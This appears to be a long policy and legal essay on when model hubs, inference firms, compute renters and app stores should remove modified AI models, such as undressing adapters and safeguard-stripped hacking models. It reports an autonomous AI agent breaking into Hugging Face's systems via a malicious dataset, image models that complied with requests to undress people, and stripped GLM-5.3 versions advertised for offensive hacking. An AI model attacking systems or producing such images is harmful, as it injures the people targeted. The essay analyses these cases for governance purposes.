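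A mistaken cutoff does more harm when the customer has fewer alternatives. The EFF (2022) classifies services on this basis. It says undersea cables have no real substitute and should be neutral about content. App stores and payment processors are "pretty much infra", because few people have the skill or resources to manage without them. Security services such as Cloudflare's usually do have substitutes. The EFF had earlier called Cloudflare's decision to drop Kiwi Farms an infrastructure intervention, but it withdrew that description after the forum came back with other software. It concluded that it could applaud the decision and still want infrastructure to be neutral.

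Balkin classifies companies by what they do, and comes to a different conclusion about Cloudflare. He groups defence services such as Cloudflare with hosting companies such as AWS, domain registrars and telecommunications companies, and thinks none of them should discriminate by content or viewpoint. He thinks payment companies should accept every customer whose business is legal, but social networks and search engines may set rules about content because they rank and personalise material and so cannot avoid judging it. A company that rents out bare machines clearly belongs with AWS in this scheme. A model hub is harder to place, since it stores files like a hosting company but also decides which models appear first in a search.

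Balkin is also concerned about procedure. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, printers needed an official's permission before they could publish, and no court had to rule on the work first. He thinks infrastructure companies have revived that system. An employee or an algorithm takes the material down, and its author cannot speak until the company changes its mind. He calls it "collateral censorship" when companies block other people's speech to avoid liability themselves. If a hub faced a heavy fine for each undressing model it missed and no penalty for removing a legitimate figure-drawing model, it would probably remove both kinds.

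These companies are also unelected. Prince and Starzak wrote that Cloudflare lacked the "political legitimacy" to determine what is online by restricting its security services. They compared dropping an offensive site to a fire department ignoring fires in the homes of immoral people. That comparison fits a company that protects websites from attack much better than one whose machines produce the nude pictures. Prince and Starzak themselves justified Cloudflare's stricter hosting rules by arguing that the organisations closest to content can judge it best.

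Mistaken enforcement often harms lawful users. According to Protect the Stack, Instagram's efforts against opioid sales led it to ban PharmacyChecker, a service that verifies online pharmacies and compares their prices but sells no drugs. Cloudflare also denied service to a social media server that hosted an Australian sex workers' collective, citing US regulations. A hub that removed every image model capable of nudity would similarly take tools from artists and medical illustrators.

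### What defenders need

Removing a dangerous tool can also hinder people trying to prevent harm. McSherry cites a Tennessee investigator who in 2017 called online platforms his most important tool for catching sex traffickers. Later legislation discouraged platforms from carrying the advertisements he relied on, and several law enforcement agencies said finding traffickers had become harder.

Hugging Face had a related problem in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. This required sending the models real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran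 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were involved in the incident (Fortune, 2026). So keeping GLM-5.2 off the hubs would probably not have prevented the attack, and it would have slowed the investigation.

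The episode counts against removing every open model that can handle attack code, and against hosted services blocking a whole subject without giving known investigators a way through. It does not show that defenders need models with their safeguards removed. GLM-5.2 was the developer's own release, and Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face advised defenders to have a model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident, so that safeguards cannot lock them out and sensitive data stays on their systems.

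### A five-question test

A provider can turn these arguments into five questions about a particular model or app:

1. Is the harm serious and clear? Making sexual images of real people without their consent meets both conditions. A model that somebody might use to write a rude letter meets neither. Illegality is good evidence that a harm is clear, though a provider may not need to wait for a conviction.
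2. Can the provider see it? The provider should be able to confirm the harm from what it normally handles, or from a report it can check, without searching through customers' private files.
3. Can it remove only the offending item? If it can act only against a whole account, it should count the lawful work that would disappear too.
4. Has a closer party failed to act? A closer party knows more about the use or can intervene more narrowly. It has failed if it refuses, ignores a reasonable deadline or cannot be found.
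5. Can the customer go elsewhere or appeal? The harder it is to replace the provider, the more the customer needs advance notice and a way to contest the decision.

A provider should not act unless the harm is serious and clear. If it cannot see the harm itself, it should ask for evidence or pass the complaint to someone who can check it. A provider that can only take broad measures needs stronger evidence than one that can remove a single file. Whether the customer has an alternative mostly affects how the provider should act, since lacking one does not entitle a customer to keep harming people.

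McSherry's list of seven questions is the closest precedent. It covers notice and appeal, competing services, and precision, but it leaves out the seriousness of the harm because she starts from a presumption against removing speech. She also asks whether users could control what they see. That is a good question about offensive posts, which a reader can filter out, but it does not help with Larch's derivative because the woman in the photograph is not the one using the software.

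### Four providers and one derivative

Suppose a model hub, a hosted-inference firm, a company that rents out bare machines and an app store all receive a complaint about Larch's derivative or the photo editor built on it.

| Question | Model hub | Hosted-inference firm | Bare compute rental | App store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, clear harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the complaint is accurate | Yes |
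| Can it see the harm? | From the model's page or by testing | In requests and outputs | Usually not | By trying the app |
| Can it remove only that item? | Yes | Yes, down to one request | Only if the machine does nothing else | The app, but seldom one function |
| Has a closer party failed? | Yes; the modifier built it for this use | Yes; the app maker sells this use | Unknown | If the app maker ignores a warning |
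| Alternative or appeal? | Other hosts; can offer an appeal | Other firms; can offer an appeal | Other clouds within hours | Few alternatives, so an appeal matters more |
| Result | Remove the model | Block the requests and withdraw the model | Pass on the complaint and wait for strong evidence | Demand a change, then remove the app |

The hub has the simplest decision if the model's page advertises undressing. A repackaged copy with a bland description is harder to judge, because the hub may have to run the model to learn what it does. In either case, the hub can remove that entry and leave Larch and its harmless derivatives up. It gains nothing by waiting for the modifier to act, because the modifier made the derivative for undressing.

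The hosted-inference firm can see the harm most clearly and has the most precise remedy. If the app maker has loaded the undressing adapter onto ordinary Larch, the firm can disable the adapter and keep serving the original model. It should act quickly, because each new picture may hurt someone. But the same access lets it inspect lawful customers' photographs, and if it kept every picture as evidence, it would create a collection of intimate images that somebody could steal.

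Whether the compute company should act depends on what the complaint contains. An accusation alone is weak grounds for switching off a machine the company cannot see inside. The company could ask the app maker for an explanation, or check its own records, as Microsoft did in the Israeli military case. If an investigator then provides convincing proof, and the machine runs only the photo editor, switching it off is justified and disrupts no other service. If the same machine also handles passport photos, the company should first give the app maker a short deadline to stop the harmful service.

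The app store cannot inspect the model on the remote server, but it can try the app as a customer would. It should tell the app maker which function to delete, and remove the app if the maker refuses. Apple followed roughly this order with Parler, although the one day it allowed was very little time to plan moderation for a social network. Deleting one function from a photo editor should be much quicker.

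The results change if the derivative has important lawful uses. Take a language model that answers questions about malware and has had its safeguards removed. A security team might use it to study an attack, and a criminal might use it to prepare one. The possible harm is serious, but it is unclear which harm will occur, if any, so the missing safeguards alone are not enough reason for a hub to delete the model. The hub could still disable a public demo or ask the model's author to restrict access. A hosted-inference firm can judge individual requests and let verified investigators do work it refuses to others. The compute company has no reason to act merely because a customer runs this model. The app store should judge the finished app by what it does, and would treat a malware scanner very differently from an app that offers to attack a stranger's computer.

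### Where critics would reject the test

People who want stricter enforcement would say that companies benefit from not looking under this test. In the letter, Hassan, the Joint Economic Committee's ranking member, quotes an AI Forensics researcher who thinks that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not excuse Hugging Face. The company has reportedly replied that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across its whole platform. Both positions could be partly right, because a company that cannot scan everything may still be able to test its most popular image editors. A fair reading of the visibility question therefore includes what a provider could learn with reasonable effort, though people can still disagree about how much effort is reasonable.

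The question about closer parties could also give everyone an excuse to wait. The hub might blame the modifier, the cloud company might blame the hub, and the app store might blame the cloud company. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay about open-weight models, divides responsibility among developers who release models, product builders who deploy them and users who deliberately misuse them. That division is sensible for assigning blame after the fact, but it doesn't settle how long a hub should wait while new victims appear. A deadline solves some of this. If the closer party has not acted by then, the next company that can see the harm should decide for itself whether to act.

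Someone worried about catastrophic misuse would object to requiring clear harm before a provider acts. If a derivative might help an amateur make a biological weapon, waiting for certainty could be disastrous. A hub could accept a well-designed evaluation as sufficient evidence, even without a known victim. But if it acts on every frightening possibility, it will remove many useful models, including some that defenders need. The clear-harm test works best for harms that a reviewer can recognise and worst for rare harms that could kill thousands of people.

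Civil liberties groups would probably object to the test for the opposite reason. Protect the Stack warns that once a process for removing content exists, governments and powerful companies will take it over. The five questions cannot prevent that, because each one concerns a single case and the danger comes from building the process. This is a good reason for compute companies, which rarely need to judge content, not to build a large system for doing so. It is a weaker reason for hubs to avoid one, because they already have to decide what they will host.

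If a customer can easily move to another provider, removing it does little damage when the decision is mistaken, but also little good when it is correct. The EFF was comfortable with Cloudflare's decision partly because Kiwi Farms could survive it. An app store's decision has larger effects either way. Before accepting much collateral damage, a provider should ask, as McSherry does, whether moderation is an effective remedy. When a hub removes one undressing model, the damage to lawful users is small enough that even a modest reduction in the model's new users would justify the effort.

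Balkin would object to letting a compute company judge seriousness at all. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that basic internet services and payment companies should consider only whether a transaction is legal, because they are badly designed for moderation and their decisions will be "arbitrary and ad hoc". He wants governments to require them to serve every lawful customer. A company under that duty could tell politicians and campaigners that it had no choice. His approach and the five questions could lead to the same decision about the photo editor where its use is a crime. For a derivative that is plainly cruel but legal, the five questions could allow a compute company with conclusive evidence to drop it, while Balkin would make the company keep serving it until legislators changed the law.

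## What the law already requires of hosts

For some models, the law determines the outcome before a provider reaches the first of the five questions. A host must remove certain material once it knows about it. It may remove much more under its own terms, and in the United States the Constitution limits government's power to make it carry material it has rejected.

Suppose someone uploads a second adapter for Larch, the invented image editor, trained to produce realistic sexual images of one actress. Her name is in the title, and the page displays four sample pictures. She is an adult and has not consented. The law may treat the adapter file differently from a demo that runs it on the hub's machines, and both differently from the pictures the adapter produces.

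### When a European host must act

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is not liable for an illegal item that a user stores with it if the host does not know the item is illegal. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it removes or blocks the item "expeditiously", for which the DSA sets no specific deadline. In a claim for damages, being aware of facts that made the illegality apparent counts as knowledge. A host that loses the protection is liable only if another law makes it so. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users store.

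A host usually gains knowledge of illegal content from a notice. Article 16 requires every host to let people report such content electronically. In a proper notice, the sender explains why the item is illegal, gives its exact location and their own name, and confirms that they are acting in good faith. The notice counts as knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice from the actress would probably meet that standard, since the hub can see her name and the pictures, and she can tell it that she never consented. A stranger's complaint would not settle whether she had consented.

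In a 2021 case about YouTube, under the older rule that the DSA carried over, the EU's Court of Justice held that general suspicion is not enough and that a host must know of specific illegal items. The AI Forensics finding that most requests to its test demos were sexual therefore does not give Hugging Face knowledge about any particular adapter. Complaints in public threads are harder to classify. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than a million Hugging Face discussions for references to the AI Act. Only 73 matched, including false positives, but in some of them users reported alleged violations. A thread lacks the formalities of a notice, but a staff member who reads it may learn enough that the host has to act.

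Whether a model file counts as illegal content depends on two definitions. The DSA's hosting rule covers "information" that a user provides, which easily includes a file of numbers. Illegal content is information that breaks EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity". Nobody can see a picture in an adapter's weights, so the second half of that definition is more useful to a complainant. The uploader could object that the illegal activity belongs to later users, and that the same reasoning would outlaw ordinary photo software. That objection is strong for Larch but weak for an adapter whose only function is to make sexual pictures of one woman. Even then, some law must forbid supplying the file before the hub can treat it as illegal.

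Data protection law may require more than the DSA does. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the Court of Justice considered a false advertisement that presented a real woman as offering sexual services. It held that the online marketplace had to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's explicit consent. The marketplace could not rely on the hosting protection to avoid these duties. The ruling may not extend to model hubs, which are not advertising sites, but a hub page with an actress's name and sexual pictures raises a similar problem.

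### The EU ban on nudification systems

EU law used to focus on manipulated sexual images rather than the AI systems that make them. The 2024 directive against sharing such images, for example, gives member states until June 2027 to change their national law. The EU has now also banned AI "nudification" systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was adopted on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The ban, now part of Article 5 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 December, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* confirmed that day.

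The ban covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing "an identifiable natural person’s intimate parts" or such a person in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a defence, such as one for authorised testing.

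Further conditions narrow the ban. Supplying a system is illegal only in two situations:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Using a system is illegal only if the deployer, meaning whoever operates it, does so in order to make the prohibited material.

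The actress adapter has an obvious purpose. Larch itself is a closer case, because it refuses such requests until somebody adds an adapter. Training an adapter probably counts as significant modification, but loading a finished one may take a user only a minute, and the regulation does not specify which of these matters. Many existing demos could not be defended on the ground that their models refuse such requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin asked nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face, in one plain sentence, to make an AI-generated person topless, and seven complied. They also used a language model to review the code of popular image and video demos, and found checks on outputs in 3% of them and on users' requests in none. They drew no legal conclusions, but it would be hard to show that those demos had adequate safeguards.

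According to the recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, the ban does not cover nude images of cartoonish bodies or of people who do not exist. A performer may consent to an adapter of herself, but its supplier must then distribute it in a way that lets people reliably collect and demonstrate her consent. A hub that deletes every model that can generate nudity goes well beyond what the ban requires.

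The ban does not mention hosts. The recitals describe the duties of deployers and of providers, who develop a system and supply it under their own name. A hub that only stores the actress adapter is probably neither. It could become a provider if it built the demo into its own product, and the app maker who sells such a product is already a provider. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from this ban.

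The adapter's uploader may also escape the ban because of how the AI Act defines an AI system and supply to the market. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes an AI system only with further parts, such as a user interface. A bare adapter may therefore fall outside the ban, though a demo is much more likely to be covered. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that some Hugging Face Spaces may qualify as AI systems because they take a user's input and generate an output. The Act also defines supply to the market as part of a commercial activity, even when the product is free, so a hobbyist might argue that he was not supplying the market. Someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes is not a deployer either, though national criminal law may still apply to him.

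The ban can still affect a host indirectly. The AI Act leaves the DSA's liability rules in place, so an illegal system on a hub can be illegal content, and a hub that receives an adequate notice about it must act or lose its protection from liability. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Search, Meta and two app stores how they were preventing the spread of nudification apps. It has also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, which would be a good place to settle whether the ban covers a bare adapter.

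National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. If the photo editor's maker took in €200,000 a year, the maximum fine would be €14,000, which he might accept as a business expense. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU. One day is too short a time to judge a law, but authorities can enforce a ban aimed mainly at suppliers only if they can find them.

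### Tool offences in the United Kingdom

English law deals with the adapter more directly. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images" of a person. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that an adapter is a complete AI system. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant supplied it for that use, so calling the actress adapter an art project would do little to protect its uploader. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

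The EU ban applies only if the person shown has not consented. The English offence has no such requirement, but defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without consent. The supplier of an adapter for a consenting performer would therefore want evidence of who could use it and what checks they had to pass.

Hosts have their own exemption, which covers any service available over the internet. A host commits no offence by storing a generator if a user outside its control provided it, the host did not know at the time what it was, and the host promptly removed or blocked it on finding out. Once the hub learns from the actress's complaint what the adapter is, it must promptly remove or block it to stay exempt. If the hub's reviewers recognise such an adapter at upload and approve it anyway, the exemption never applies.

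Running a demo is riskier for a host than storing an adapter, because the exemption covers storing information and a host that also runs the adapter for visitors may be supplying a service. The host could argue that it rents out general-purpose machines and that the user who built the demo is the supplier. That argument would be more convincing from an automated hosting service than from a company that had promoted the demo on its front page. Directors and managers can be prosecuted personally if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new law.

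Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a stricter offence for tools that make child sexual abuse images. It covers possession as well as making and supply, and the maximum sentence is five years. Hosts have a similar exemption. In July 2026 the official text still listed no start date for the offence, so a provider needs to check whether ministers have since set one. A hub that keeps a copy of a suspicious model to test it could itself be committing a crime, but the Act has a defence for preventing, detecting or investigating crime. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can also permit relevant organisations to possess such tools for testing.

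Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Childrens Wellbeing and Schools Act* describes a further offence, under section 77, of providing, maintaining or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation or abuse. An ordinary hub that overlooked a bad file would lack that intention.

Separate rules cover the pictures. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of another adult without consent, or to ask someone to create one (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). The offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. It applies to the person who typed the request even if they never show anyone the result.

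Platforms will also have 48 hours to remove an intimate image after someone reports that it was shared without consent. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) notes that executives could face prison or a fine if they fail, without reasonable excuse, to comply with a removal order from Ofcom, the communications regulator. The 48-hour duty had not yet taken effect when Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* described it after the Act passed in April. It will apply to regulated services where users share content with each other, which probably include model hubs. Under this duty, the hub would have to remove the four sample pictures but not the adapter beside them.

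### American law and the published picture

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 has a similar gap, because it does not criminalize making an intimate image and keeping it, or supplying the software. Under the Act, it is a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real picture. For a forged image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it.

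Since 19 May 2026, platforms covered by the Act have also had to offer a removal process. The person in the picture, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the picture, states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent and gives contact details. The platform must remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can penalise platforms that do not comply.

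A covered platform is mainly one that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content". A hub full of users' models and sample pictures seems to fit, although models are not among the Act's examples. The actress could therefore get the four pictures removed within two days, but the adapter that made them would remain available. The Act penalizes platforms that miss the deadline but protects those that remove a picture in good faith, even if it proves to be lawful. This gives a busy platform an incentive to remove lawful pictures too, which is what worried Balkin.

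Section 230, a 1996 law, can give hosts a defence against other American claims. Under its best-known clause, no online service shall be treated "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If the actress sued the hub under state privacy law for distributing the adapter, the hub would argue that the uploader provided it. That argument is likely to succeed in many cases, but Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or claims under intellectual property law. Some courts have also allowed claims about a company's own product design.

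The defence is much less certain for pictures from the hub's demo. Under Section 230, a company loses protection for information that it helped create or develop. In a 2008 case about the housing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The actress would argue that the picture did not exist until the hub's machine made it. The hub would answer that the user wrote the request, a stranger supplied the adapter, and its computers only followed instructions. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or organising other people's content and so might not be protected. Section 230's two sponsors have also said that it should not cover generative AI output. Neither view binds a court, but a company that runs models for the public would be unwise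 to depend on this immunity.

The table shows where each rule applies to the actress adapter.

| Rule | Adapter file | Hosted demo | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The host must act once it knows the file is illegal | The same for a user's stored code; doubtful protection for what the host generates | The host must act on illegal pictures that users post |
| EU nudification ban | Uncertain, because a bare adapter may not be an AI system | Covers whoever supplies it commercially, including a host that does so under its own name | Outside the ban; other EU and national laws apply |
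| English tool offence | Covered; a host is exempt if it did not know and then acts promptly | Covered; the exemption for storage may not protect a host that runs it | Outside the offence; creating them is a separate crime |
| US Take It Down Act | Not covered | Not covered | Covered once someone publishes them |
| US Section 230 (a shield for hosts) | Probably protects the host from many civil claims | Doubtful | Protects the host for users' posts; doubtful for its own machines' outputs |

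### Removing models that the law allows

A hub can forbid adapters of real people in its terms of service and remove this one for breaking them, even before the legal questions in the table are settled. It can apply the same rule to a cartoon version that the EU ban doesn't cover. In the United States, another clause of Section 230 protects a service that in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the material is constitutionally protected. The Parler ruling shows how much protection a host's contract can add.

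European hosts have similar freedom, with more conditions. Article 7 of the DSA lets a host look for illegal content voluntarily without losing its liability protection for doing so. Article 14 requires it to describe its restrictions in its terms and apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. Hosts must also give affected users reasons, and larger platforms must offer an appeal. A hub that removed the actress adapter but kept an otherwise identical one of a politician its staff disliked would struggle to defend that decision in Europe.

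### Laws that would force a host to carry models

Texas and Florida tried to restrict this freedom in 2021. Texas barred the largest social networks from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida limited how platforms could treat political candidates and news organisations. Technology trade groups challenged both laws, and the Supreme Court ruled on them together in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024.

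The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was constitutional, because the lower courts had considered mainly feeds such as Facebook's, and not the laws' effects on other services, such as direct messages. But a majority explained how the First Amendment applies to those feeds. When a platform selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, it makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices merely because it wants a different balance of opinions. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with sending the cases back, considered these passages non-binding.

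A model hub has a fair argument that *Moody* protects it too, because it publishes a content policy, ranks search results and features some models over others. The argument is weaker for model weights than for the posts and videos the Court was discussing, because a reader can't understand a file of weights, although some American appeals courts have treated computer code as speech. The majority also left open how it would treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and a list of models sorted by downloads is close to that.

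A company that only rents out machines has a weaker claim, because it does not present a collection of speech. A law of the kind Balkin favours, requiring such companies to serve every lawful customer, would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than the same law applied to a hub. In Europe, the DSA does not generally require hosts to carry lawful material, though contract and competition law can restrict when they may refuse a customer.

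A hub that relies on *Moody* could also lose some of its immunity. In August 2024 a federal appeals court heard a claim against TikTok over a video of a dangerous challenge. TikTok's algorithm had recommended the video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. The court reasoned that Section 230 does not protect a platform's curation if that curation is the platform's own speech, as *Moody* suggests, because the law covers only other people's information. Another appeals court took a broader view of the immunity in 2025, in a case about Facebook's algorithm. Under the TikTok reasoning, a hub that only stored the actress adapter would have a better defence than one that had recommended it to visitors.

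## Writing a rule for modified models

A hub that removes some legal models needs a written rule that uploaders can follow and staff can apply. "No harmful models" is too vague for either group. "No models that can produce nudity" is clear, but it would remove an anatomy teacher's image model along with an adapter trained to make sexual pictures of one actress.

### Why content rules and product rules both fit badly

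Most rules concern either content, such as a picture that a reviewer can judge by looking at it, or products, such as a lock pick that a regulator can judge by what it does. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate because a model can contain content and is also an open-ended tool.

A model contains content partly because it memorises some of its training data. GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its data. If users can easily extract an illegal text from a model, Gorwa and Veale see little reason to treat its host differently from one that stores the text in a compressed file. A model can also produce content that was not in its data in that form, such as a new sentence in a real person's voice or a biography pieced together from scattered posts. The hub usually cannot see the training data, and even a reviewer who read all of it might not foresee what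 the model would produce.

People may use a model in ways its developer never considered. Gorwa and Veale write that a hub can judge a model by the use its developer intended, by misuse that has already happened, or by the misuse its capabilities make likely. They compare these approaches to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (liability without fault). Intended use is the easiest to judge, because a model's name and description often reveal it. The hub has to follow events elsewhere to learn about actual misuse, and it needs technical experts to predict future misuse.

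### Early cases at three hubs

In 2022, Hugging Face blocked a hateful language model called GPT-4chan. Its maker had trained it on more than 130 million posts from one board of the forum 4chan, then let it post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case, only terms that let it remove anything "at our sole discretion". Staff discussed the decision on the model's public page, where one user objected that "a model is a tool". An employee later explained that staff could find no licence or gate that would restrict the model to research.

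The policy Hugging Face published that August had guidelines for comments, but for models it only invited public discussion. In June 2023 the company put comments and models under one list of restrictions. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explained that models' risks need deeper analysis than those of static content, and it made consent a core value. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company promised to consider a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

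GitHub had faced similar problems with ordinary software. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers that hacking groups were already using. Security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and the removal made them suspicious because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then drafted a ban on malware tools that supported "ongoing and active attacks". After users objected, it adopted a narrower rule against using GitHub's own servers to deliver malware, which left researchers free to publish dangerous code.

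GitHub was less successful with a program that undressed women in photographs. Its creator withdrew it in 2019, but other people reconstructed the model and uploaded copies. GitHub removed them under a rule against posting pornography, although a model file is not a pornographic picture. Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in autumn 2023. GitHub left up a popular face-swapping tool, whose maintainers had written that it was not for "inappropriate content", and for a time required people to log in before downloading it.

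Civitai, a hub for image models, started with terms copied from a standard hosting agreement. By late 2023 it had banned suggestive portrayals of real people, who could appear only in "conservative high school dress code". A human moderator checked new images from a model of a real person only if the uploader had labeled the model that way, and someone planning to make fake nudes had good reason not to. The rule also applied to images and did not specify when to remove a model. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after another policy change, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. This simpler approach meant reviewers no longer had to guess what each model was for, but it also removed models used for harmless parody and fan art.

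### Five triggers for a rule

A trigger is the fact that brings a model under the rule. The table compares five.

| Trigger | Evidence needed | What it covers wrongly | How an uploader could comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Tests of the model | General models with many lawful uses | Publish selective test results |
| What it was trained on | A list of the data, or clear traces of it in outputs | Detectors and research models trained on harmful material | Describe the data vaguely or not at all |
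| How the uploader advertises it | Name, description, samples and links | Jokes, careless boasts and tools for authorised security work | Choose a neutral name and add a disclaimer |
| Removal of its safeguards | The uploader's statement, or a comparison with the original | Research, fiction and security work | Drop the label or leave a few token refusals |
| Proof of harmful use | A victim's report or outputs traced to the model | General models that a few people misuse | Upload it again under another name |

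A capability trigger is the hardest to evade, because an uploader can rename a model much more easily than change what it does. It is also the broadest. For example, Larch, the invented image editor, can make sexual pictures once someone loads an adapter, so a carelessly written capability rule would ban Larch itself.

Training data can reveal a purpose that the uploader conceals. A model trained only on pictures of one actress and on pornography is probably for making pornography of her. But a company could train a hate-speech detector on the same posts used to train GPT-4chan. Uploaders also seldom give the details a reviewer would need. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 image models advertised for uses that hubs restrict and found that only 26 named their training data in the field provided for it.

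Advertising is easy to check and often makes a model's purpose clear, but a reviewer who reads only one page can miss it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model of a celebrity. The model's file name did not mention pornography, but it was in a directory with many models that were clearly for pornographic use.

GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* handles this better than GitHub's old ban on pornography. It prohibits projects that are designed for, promote or "suggest in any way" the use of AI tools to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed, which sites it links to and what support its maintainers give. A neutral name would not protect an uploader who answered users' questions about undressing their classmates in photos.

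Proof of harmful use is the most persuasive evidence, but it comes only after someone has been hurt, and people can seldom tell from a fake picture which model made it. 404 Media had evidence that people had used Civitai's likeness models to make non-consensual pornography. When the publication asked Hugging Face about copies of those models on its hub, the company did not reply.

None of the five works well alone. For most harms, a hub would do best to judge a modified model by its purpose and treat the other facts as evidence of that purpose. An uploader can disguise one or two of those facts, but disguising them all while still attracting the intended users is much harder.

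### A removal that Hugging Face did not explain

The scope of Hugging Face's policy on hacking depends on a few words. The policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record kept by a service that monitors companies' terms. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* count code, data and software as content, so the policy covers models.

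The phrase about design is a purpose test. The phrase about malicious code is harder to apply, because a model writes whatever its user requests. Depending on how broadly it is read, the phrase could cover every model that can program well or only models that exist to write malware. Both phrases appear under the heading "Platform Abuse, Security Violations and Spam", which ConductAtlas also reproduces. The same part of the policy covers cryptomining and unauthorised bots, so the drafters may have been thinking mainly about attacks on Hugging Face itself.

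Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that helped Hugging Face investigate its July break-in, soon tested this wording. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It released them on 25 August 2026. On its Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai advertises the model's "Emergent Cyber Capability". In a benchmark of 869 exploitation tasks, the model completed 105 within a two-hour limit, while its predecessor completed 29.

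In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards, which its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader still offered another stripped version of GLM-5.3, which users could download by accepting some conditions. Other uploaders were still advertising models for offensive hacking. One page claimed that its model had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record typing) in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed only the one model.

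The five triggers help narrow down why Hugging Face removed the model. Capability cannot be the reason, since Z.ai's original stayed up. As far as outsiders can tell, training data doesn't distinguish the removed model from the uploader's other version. If removing safeguards were enough, Hugging Face would have had to delete that other version and thousands more. Proof of harmful use would explain the decision only if the company had unpublished evidence about this one model. Advertising fits best, because the removed model had the more explicit name, but it doesn't explain why the model that had supposedly written ransomware stayed up. Staff may simply have received a complaint about one page and not looked for others.

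The removed model's advertising was also less conclusive than it sounds, because "offensive security" is the usual name for the work of specialists whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A rule based on the word "offensive" would catch these specialists. Permission from the system's owner matters more than that word, and Hugging Face's phrase "unauthorized access" at least refers to permission.

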